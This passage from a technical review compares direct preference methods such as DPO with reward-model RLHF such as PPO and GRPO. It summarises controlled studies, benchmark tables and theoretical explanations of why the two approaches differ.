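| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On dialogue, the ordinary PPO system achieved 94% of the final gain. On introductory programming problems, it scored less than half as high as the model it started from. A researcher who tested a PPO implementation only on dialogue would therefore not notice the problem. The moving reference also changes what PPO optimises, since the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original model. Xu and colleagues intended this because they thought a fixed reference kept the policy too close to the fine-tuned model on hard tasks.

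With Llama-2-7B as the starting model and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues as the data, GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. In an iterative version of DPO, the current policy writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the result. GPT-4 preferred PPO to this version by 36% to 28%. On the separate reward model, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so training on the policy's own samples closed about 60% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO.

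On a safety task, DPO's results depended heavily on its training data. Each pair in the SafeRLHF dataset has labels for helpfulness and safety, and Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. When training started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, the PPO model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and the DPO model 55.4%. DPO's rate rose to 71.8% when the starting model had first been trained on safe responses from SafeRLHF, to 80.8% after the researchers also removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and to 95.8% after they removed pairs in which both were safe as well.

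Removing the safe pairs took away the examples that taught helpfulness, and DPO's helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. Four rounds of iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, reaching 99.9%, but the helpfulness score was still −2.96. PPO's helpfulness score was 1.69 when it started from the original model and 4.47 when it started from the one trained on safe responses.

The largest differences were in programming, where the reward came from test cases rather than human preferences or a learned reward model. PPO received 10 points for a program that passed every test and nothing otherwise. On CodeContest, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than the fine-tuned model at all three sizes tested. PPO did better than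 the fine-tuned model at 13 and 34 billion parameters but slightly worse at 7 billion.

DPO's score of zero suggests a failed training run more than a limit of the method. After one pass over the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues improved PPO by changing its implementation, but in trying to improve DPO they varied only its data and starting model. The learning rate may also have been too high, since Lambert remarked that people needed months to find the unusually low rates that suit DPO.

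Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained one strong open model with both algorithms on several preference datasets and tested the resulting models on a broad set of benchmarks. PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. A comparison of 14 preference datasets showed that the choice of data affected performance more than the choice of algorithm. The best datasets were synthetic and varied, with separate ratings for different aspects of each response. Correctly labeling which response was better also mattered more than the quality of the responses.

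By the end of 2024, the evidence favoured well-tuned PPO over DPO on fixed data, by a wide margin on programming and a small one elsewhere. Later studies confirmed that training on the policy's own samples helps, but not that PPO is the best way to do it.

### An equal tuning budget for 17 algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave every algorithm the same amount of tuning. For each one, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm, which makes 27 combinations per task. The study took over 3,500 training runs, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

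The 17 algorithms included several simpler relatives of PPO. REINFORCE, published in 1992, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, without PPO's limit on the size of a step. Best-of-n cloning samples several responses and trains the policy to imitate the best. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with one another, so it needs no value function. Its advantage for response i is

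$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a policy generates four answers to a mathematics problem, and only one is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

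The best performers were IPO, DPO, GRPO, best-of-n cloning and REINFORCE, particularly when REINFORCE subtracted a baseline from the reward. PPO was not among them, and Spangher and colleagues suggest that it is overconstrained because it limits both the size of each step and the distance from the reference policy. Their list of best settings only partly supports their claim that the best runs tended to use weak KL penalties. A third of those settings use the strongest penalty they tried, including DPO's on both tasks that used a learned reward model. Two thirds use the lowest learning rate in the search, so the best value for many algorithms may be lower still.

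This result does not necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues. PPO needed three specific changes to do well in their experiments, and Spangher and colleagues' search varied none of them. A developer with a fixed budget and no specialist knowledge may well get better results from a simpler method, though PPO may be the better choice for one who can work on its details.

The DPO in this study also differs from the method that Rafailov and colleagues published because it is online, with new preferences collected on the policy's responses during training. Its strong results therefore don't show how well DPO works on a fixed dataset. They are consistent with the gains that Xu and colleagues got from iterative DPO, and suggest that the contrastive loss is competitive with fresh data.

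The study cannot order the leading methods reliably. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained policy with the fine-tuned starting model on 200 prompts, and this judge was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, a policy with a true win rate of p appears to win

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

of its comparisons. True win rates of 60% and 70% would appear as 54% and 58%, while the margin of error with 200 prompts is about seven points. Spangher and colleagues also warn that some policies got high rewards by repeating the same output.

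### Twenty DPO variants and four model sizes

Most of the losses that changed DPO's assumptions in 2023 and 2024 were published with evidence that they beat it. Li (2026) retested many of them in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using one code base, OXRL, in which offline methods differ only in how they calculate the loss. The study included about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its main test was GSM8K, the set of school math problems on which KTO had shown its largest gain over DPO.

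The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, so no person judged them. Supervised fine-tuning used the correct solutions supplied with the dataset. The online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO that calculates its loss token by token. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
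| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

Online reinforcement learning led DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but was slightly behind it at 0.5 billion. At the larger size, it took 2.8 hours of processor time per run, compared with 20 minutes for DPO. Li explains that the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. This fits the way GRPO works, because it compares attempts at the same problem and learns little when all of them are wrong. If all problems were equally hard, a model that is right 20% of the time would get all four attempts wrong on 41% of problems, while a model that is right 31% of the time would do so on 23%.

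The lead is specific to one online method. Li also tested two versions of GRPO that calculate the loss over whole responses. At 1.5 billion parameters, they scored 39.6% and 5.2%, both below DPO. None of the three versions used a KL penalty, and the rewards did not come from human preferences, so the comparison is not a close test of reward-model RLHF.

To compare losses, Li trained DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data.) With 19 variants, at least one is likely to look better than DPO by luck, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. No variant was significantly better than DPO after this correction. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

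Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO, but the data don't support so small a figure. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO (53.9% against 49.8%), yet the difference was not significant in the corrected test. Because DPO's results varied so much between seeds, a variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to reach significance. The test could therefore rule out large improvements but not moderate ones.

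A software error also weakens the results. The component that orders the data ignored the seed, so repeated runs were often identical. Li found and corrected the error, then repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds and got the same ranking of the offline methods. In the study of variants, however, 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss for every seed, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy that the paper reports for all of them.

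SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li used default settings instead of tuning each variant, with β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO. At these values, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected one's by 5 for the reward gap to equal the margin, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example with β = 2 and a margin of 1. With such a large required difference, SimPO's updates stay at nearly full strength on every pair, however well the policy has already learned it.

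### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

SimPO was the worst of the trained offline methods at the three smaller model sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the change to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used low-rank adaptation, but this is probably not the cause, because at 3 billion parameters low-rank adaptation gave nearly the same results as training all the weights.

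The scoring method explains much of the reversal. The main figures include only correct answers in the required format, but Li also reports a more lenient score that accepts a correct number in other formats. On the lenient score at 7 billion parameters, DPO ranks first with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and supervised fine-tuning (80.3%).

Formatting also accounts for the apparent collapse in accuracy at 3 billion parameters. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. In the run for which Li gives both figures, supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%. DPO lowered the lenient score to 42.9%.

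Even under strict scoring, the evidence that SimPO beats DPO at 7 billion parameters is weak. Changing the random seed did not change the results at that size, so each method effectively has one run. SimPO leads by two points on 1,319 problems, and the sampling error on that difference is about 1.4 points. Li had no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether reinforcement learning keeps its lead in larger models.

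The methods differed widely only on the kind of problem used in training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, they spanned only 0.5 points, which is within sampling error. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models all scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one.

### Performance outside the training domain

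People often use a model on topics that its preference data did not cover. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO perform in this situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from a source domain and tested the models on a different target domain. The pairs of domains were Reddit posts and news articles for summarisation, engineering and cooking for question answering, and cybercrime and violence for safety.

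The next table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to a human-written one. Fine-tuning and preference training both used only Reddit data.

| Method | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

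Karouzos and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap between a method's score on Reddit posts, the source domain, and its score on news. DPO's gap is 31.8 points and GRPO's is 3.8, so they conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain while GRPO avoids this. But DPO, PPO and GRPO do about equally well on news. DPO's gap is large because it does much better on Reddit posts, which is not a good reason to prefer GRPO. PPO's gap is negative because its Reddit score fell to 15 points below the starting model's, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training.

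The results for OLMo-3-7B also count against a general advantage for online methods. When fine-tuning used both domains and preference training used Reddit data, DPO won 66.9% of comparisons on news, GRPO 55.9% and PPO 42.9%. The PPO system seems to have been weak throughout. With added synthetic preferences from the target domain, safety scores for Llama-3.1-8B rose above 95% on that domain with every method except PPO.

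These synthetic preferences affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. A larger teacher model wrote a response to each prompt in the target domain, and the researchers labelled it as preferred to the original human response. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on news from 36.1% to 83.4%. DPO on the synthetic pairs reached 78.5%, so the contrastive stage did not improve on supervised fine-tuning here. Using a tenth of the synthetic data gave nearly the same results.

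To separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the data's relevance, the researchers also had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts. A model trained with DPO on these summaries won 62.9% of comparisons on news, 4.8 points more than one trained with DPO on the original Reddit preferences. Synthetic news data added another 15.6 points, so most of the gain came from training in the right domain.

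Preference training made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measured how much their meanings differed, using one minus the average similarity of their sentence embeddings. The score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With synthetic preferences from the news domain, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the offline methods, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO, the clearest advantage of online training in the study. The researchers suggest that training the policy on its own samples, with a KL penalty, keeps it from copying the teacher's style as closely.

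About 10% of the summaries from models trained on synthetic data followed a template in which "the article discusses" one thing and the author "argues" or "advises" another. The teacher used this template at about the same rate. Only about 0.2% of human summaries and summaries from models trained on source data followed it. The judge saw one summary at a time, and each was fluent, so the repetition across summaries did not lower the win rate.

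### Length, tuning and the choice of test

In many comparisons, a person or a model picks the better of two responses. These judges often prefer longer responses, which favours any method that increases length. Suppose two policies write equally good answers, but one policy's extra length adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge prefers its answer. That policy then wins σ(0.4) ≈ 60% of comparisons.

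Length-controlled evaluation estimates the effect of length from the judge's choices, then calculates what the win rate would be if the two responses were equally long. In this example it would return 50%. The correction can be large, as when it removed SLiC-HF's lead over PPO. It can also be too large, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful that the shorter one lacks, and the adjustment may remove part of that advantage.

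A judge's bias towards longer answers can favour either direct methods or reward-model RLHF. Direct methods that sum log-probabilities over a response, such as contrastive preference optimization, can produce much longer answers than those that average them, such as SimPO. In reward-model RLHF, PPO can exploit a reward model's bias towards length, and a judge with the same bias will then favour the result. Xu and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues report win rates as raw percentages of the judge's choices, with no adjustment for length, so length may have contributed to the differences between methods. Spangher and colleagues limited the problem in one task with a reward that combined ROUGE and a length penalty.

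Judges can also miss differences that matter to users. Karouzos and colleagues found that models trained on engineering answers responded to cooking questions in terms of heat and fat, and the ordinary judge still rated those responses helpful. When they told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the domain, the score for DPO trained on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the score for DPO trained on synthetic cooking data rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The ordinary judge had understated the gap between them by about seven points.

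Tests with exact answers avoid these biases but can reward formatting instead, as SimPO's strict and lenient scores show. They also cover only tasks with checkable answers, which favours reinforcement learning with a reliable reward over methods designed for human preferences.

A method that is tuned more than another can lead by chance alone. Suppose each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, and its settings make no difference. The best of 27 runs will be about four points above the method's average, and the best of three about 1.7 points above. A researcher who tries 27 settings for one method and three for another would therefore report a lead of more than two points between equally good methods. Most of the differences that Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO are about that size. Scoring the chosen settings in new runs removes this advantage,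 but few studies of language models have the resources for many repeats.

Some properties of a model change little under any of the algorithms, so a benchmark that measured only these would show no difference between them. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO and RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE. They gave the model similar text in African American English and Standard American English and measured which personality traits it associated with each speaker. None of the three methods changed the overall pattern much. The comparison was not fully controlled, because RLOO used a reward model that other researchers had trained on different data.

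### The lack of controlled tests for Bayesian methods

Few studies have tested a Bayesian method against well-tuned RLHF at scale, and none of the controlled comparisons above includes one. The 17 algorithms that Spangher and colleagues tested and the 51 in Li's code base all use either a reward without an uncertainty estimate or no reward model.

The available evidence comes from the developers of each method. The evidence for Laplace-LoRA covers only best-of-n sampling, while VRM and RAPO were tested by training policies with PPO. RAPO has no prior. Its advantage may partly reflect a PPO baseline that needed a smaller radius or better tuning, since ordinary PPO at the largest radius left Qwen2.5-7B worse than its reference policy more often than not.

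## Why direct and reward-model training give different results

DPO is derived from the objective of reward-model RLHF, yet the two methods often produce policies of different quality in controlled comparisons. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* when the results should agree. The conditions behind DPO's derivation must hold, including that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the comparisons cover every relevant response. RLHF also needs a reward model that can represent the true reward. Real training falls short of each of these conditions, which harms the two methods to different degrees.

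### Responses missing from the data

Xu and colleagues, who found that a tuned PPO beat DPO, also constructed a case with three responses and a single comparison. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives y₃. The dataset records only that someone preferred y₁ to y₂. If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\tfrac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

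The loss is zero whenever b, the probability of y₂, is zero, regardless of how the rest of the probability is distributed. A policy that assigns 0.1 to y₁, 0 to y₂ and 0.9 to y₃ therefore minimises the loss. Reward-model RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies the reference probability of y₃, which is zero, by exp(reward/β).

Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that every policy reward-model RLHF can reach from a dataset minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but that some minimisers of the DPO loss are policies RLHF cannot reach. Dropping the reward model therefore does not remove the policies that exploit its errors.

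The probability of exactly zero makes the example more extreme than real training. A language model gives every response some probability, so RLHF is only partly protected. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of 0.01, splitting the rest evenly between y₁ and y₂. If the reward model scores y₃ no higher than y₁, the optimal RLHF policy gives y₃ a probability of at most about 0.02. If the reward model wrongly scores y₃ 5 points above y₁ and puts y₂ far below both, that probability rises to about 0.75.

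Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from learning to produce them.

### Coverage

The example does not show how much data would be enough. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) address this question in *The Importance of Online Data* in terms of coverage, which they measure by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). They assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, so a large ratio means that the trained policy gives a response much more often than it appears in the data.

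They object to earlier counterexamples, including the one above, for assuming unanimous preferences and arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Their own counterexample allows only small errors. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability equally between two responses with equal rewards, so that it is already the optimal policy. DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.1 too low for both responses. At β = 1, the learned policy then gives each response a probability of about 0.45 instead of 0.5. The remaining 0.095 can go to a third response that the reference policy never gives. The KL divergence is then infinite, and so is the loss on the KL-penalised objective, although the mean squared error on the data is only 0.01.

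Here too, the KL divergence is infinite only because the reference policy gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in ten billion, the divergence would be about 1.9, which is still a large departure for an error of 0.1 in the implicit rewards.

Reward-model RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If every learned reward lies between −R and R, the optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, which gives

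$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] \;\le\; 2R$$

The policy therefore stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β, and the data only have to cover policies inside that limit. Song and colleagues call this local coverage. DPO needs global coverage, a limit on the ratio for every policy it might learn. In both cases, the trained policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data and C is the largest ratio that the relevant kind of coverage allows. The bound includes C because an error on a rare response hardly affects ε. A response with reference probability 0.001 and a reward error of 3 adds only 0.009 to ε, but the error matters a great deal if the trained policy gives that response half the time.

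The theory explains the direction of the difference between the methods better than its size. If DPO could learn any policy at all, C would have to be at least the number of possible responses, which is so large that the guarantee would be worthless. Local coverage can also be poor, since a KL divergence of 2 still allows a response with probability 0.1 to be almost 500 million times as likely as under the reference policy. Song and colleagues also assume bounded rewards for RLHF but not for DPO. They justify this on the grounds that people commonly clip or normalise a reward model's scores, which has no natural counterpart for implicit rewards.

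### Networks that cannot represent the optimum

Even with perfect coverage, the methods would give different results if one of the networks were too limited. Shi and colleagues compare the best policy each method can find given unlimited data.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO equal or better |
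| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF equal or better | Either can be better |

With an accurate reward model, RLHF finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the recorded choices, which may be a different policy. If the reward model is inaccurate, RLHF passes its errors on to the policy. DPO avoids these errors because it has no separate reward model.

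*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how badly DPO can fail when the policy is limited. Its example has the same rewards as this report's three-response example, 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, but the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ. Raising θ multiplies the probability of B relative to A by some factor and divides the probability of C relative to A by the same factor, so the policy cannot favour both B and C over A.

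Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, and people prefer B. With β = 1, DPO matches their choices by setting θ = 1, which lowers the probability of C, the best response. RLHF with the correct rewards instead sets θ close to −1.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A against B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
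| RLHF with correct rewards | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

In this example, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often. If most comparisons were between B and C instead, θ would move in the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO always fits the true preference probabilities as closely as the policy can represent them, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. When no perfect fit exists, the policy DPO chooses therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

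A language model has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but it also has vastly more responses to rank. Shi and colleagues give a reason why a policy may run short of capacity before a reward model does. A reward model scores finished responses, while a policy chooses one token at a time and has to account for the rewards of the possible continuations. For example, if half of the reference policy's continuations of some first word earn a reward of 2 and the other half earn 0, then at β = 1 the optimal policy has to value that word at log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43. A reward model doesn't need to learn this number, which depends on the reference policy as well as on human preferences.

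Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better, though there it apparently also had better information, because its training labels followed the true reward.

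They use the same theory to explain earlier results, such as PPO's large lead on programming tasks, where test cases supplied a perfect reward. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward, the classifier's scores, instead of a learned reward model.

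### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. The offsets are meant to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so that this part no longer distorts θ. A constraint permits only offsets that would leave RLHF's choice of policy unchanged.

In the three-response example, the constraint requires B and C to have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 for both and 0 for A, with θ = −0.5, reproduces all the reward gaps exactly, regardless of which pair is most common. The policy now favours C, but θ moves only about half as far as under RLHF. The method matches RLHF exactly only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference policy.

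The theory covers all possible responses, which far outnumber the policy's weights, so many sets of offsets satisfy the constraint. But a real training set has far fewer responses than a language model has weights, so usually only offsets of zero satisfy it exactly. AuxDPO enforces the constraint through a penalty, so its effect in practice depends on how strict that penalty is.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro's own questions, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They did not test reward-model RLHF, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap it was designed to close.

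### Learning from limited comparisons

A reward model may also need fewer comparisons. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simple task with responses of two tokens and d features, of which only k affect the reward. A reward model can ignore the irrelevant features. The policy has to combine the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, which can make all d features relevant. With n comparisons, the error in the learned reward is roughly

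$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000. If we ignore constants, DPO needs about three times as much data.

However, the reward model achieves this rate only with a method that fixes the number of relevant features in advance, which usually takes too much computation to be practical. The practical alternative only guarantees an error within the square root of that rate. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can do no better than d/n when n is at least around d², or a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the practical method guarantees an error of 0.019, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for reward models trained with the practical method, and ordinary reward-model training uses neither method.

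Shi and colleagues tested the two methods directly by training the same GPT-2 model as a reward model and with DPO, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of safety or overall quality. When data was scarcer, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This agrees with the theory, though the model, at 774 million parameters, is small by current standards.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

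The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, so the chosen response can become less probable during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with one prompt and single-token responses, although others had attributed it to small models, long responses or conflicting training examples.

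Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. The model was first fine-tuned on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mainly forms of "Yes" and "No" |
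| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Including "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Including "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The shift in the third row is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or spacing. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

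The results differ because of how a language model represents words. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector matches that state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction that separates the preferred token from the rejected one. Suppose a single number describes each token, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, and "No" is preferred to "Never". If the hidden state is 0, each token has a probability of one third. Moving the hidden state to 1 makes "No" 2.7 times as probable as "Never", but the probability of "No" falls to 0.11 and that of "Yes" rises to 0.84, because "Yes" lies further in the same direction.

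For longer responses, the effect also depends on the model's hidden states throughout the response. Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how much the hidden states of a chosen and a rejected response overlap. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, and the log-probability of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict these falls.

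In the most serious result, training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each request and marked refusals as preferred. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models had written the training responses themselves, so sampling from the starting policy doesn't prevent the problem.

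### When a fall is correct

Training can correctly lower the probability of a preferred response. In the original three-response example, the optimal policy makes A and B less likely than the reference policy does, because C is better than both. This would still be the ideal result if the dataset compared only A and B, even though people preferred B to A.

To reach C from such data, the policy would have to generalise. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features lie on a line. The data cover only the first and middle responses. The reward they print ranks the first response highest, which contradicts the behaviour they describe, but the argument works with the weights reversed. If people prefer the middle response to the first, a policy that relies on these features extrapolates that the third is better still, so it raises the third response's probability and lowers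 the other two.

They also simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with 10,000 comparisons covering only 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50, but DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised its probability while the probability of the preferred training responses fell. In a second simulation, the responses were unrelated to each other, and DPO moved probability to unseen responses regardless of their quality. A fall in the probability of the preferred responses is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and developers also have to check which responses the policy now produces.

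### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Unlike the systems that Gao and colleagues studied, DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, but its implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC at different KL budgets, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Changing the shape of the contrastive loss therefore did not prevent over-optimisation at these sizes. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models.

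This result fits Xu and colleagues' proof that policies exploiting a reward model's errors also minimise the DPO loss. The result also makes β a less reliable control on drift from the reference policy than the formula suggests. DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but when Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries for five passes over the data, the policy drifted much further with DPO than with a method that penalised drift on fresh samples.

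### Online and iterative DPO

Online and iterative DPO train on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to favour an unseen response such as y₃, that response soon appears in the comparisons, and training lowers its probability if it is labelled worse. This fits the gains Xu and colleagues got from iterative DPO on dialogue.

How developers choose the new pairs also matters. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler called PILAF, which draws some pairs from the current policy. For the others, it draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and one from a version pulled back towards it. With these pairs, online DPO approximately maximises the same objective as RLHF.

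The approximation gets worse as rewards grow or when the implicit reward fits badly. In tests on GPT-2-large with the true reward multiplied by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF had a clear advantage when the multiplier was 4. Shi and colleagues also prove that fresh data can't always make up for a policy network that is too limited, even with PILAF. But if the reward model and the policy have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

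Online DPO gives up some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive, because the policy has to generate text during training and a person or model has to label it. When a reward model supplies the labels, as in the iterative DPO of Xu and colleagues, its errors can affect the policy again.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to them. In the three-response case of Xu and colleagues, the penalty would take effect as soon as the policy began to produce y₃.

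The next table compares the methods on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and results averaged over three runs.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The win rates varied by up to 2.5 points between runs, so the evidence is stronger for the larger model. The reduction in KL divergence is clear at both sizes.

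Gains in general chat were smaller. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09, almost the same as the original model's 8.10, while DPO lowered the score to 7.75.

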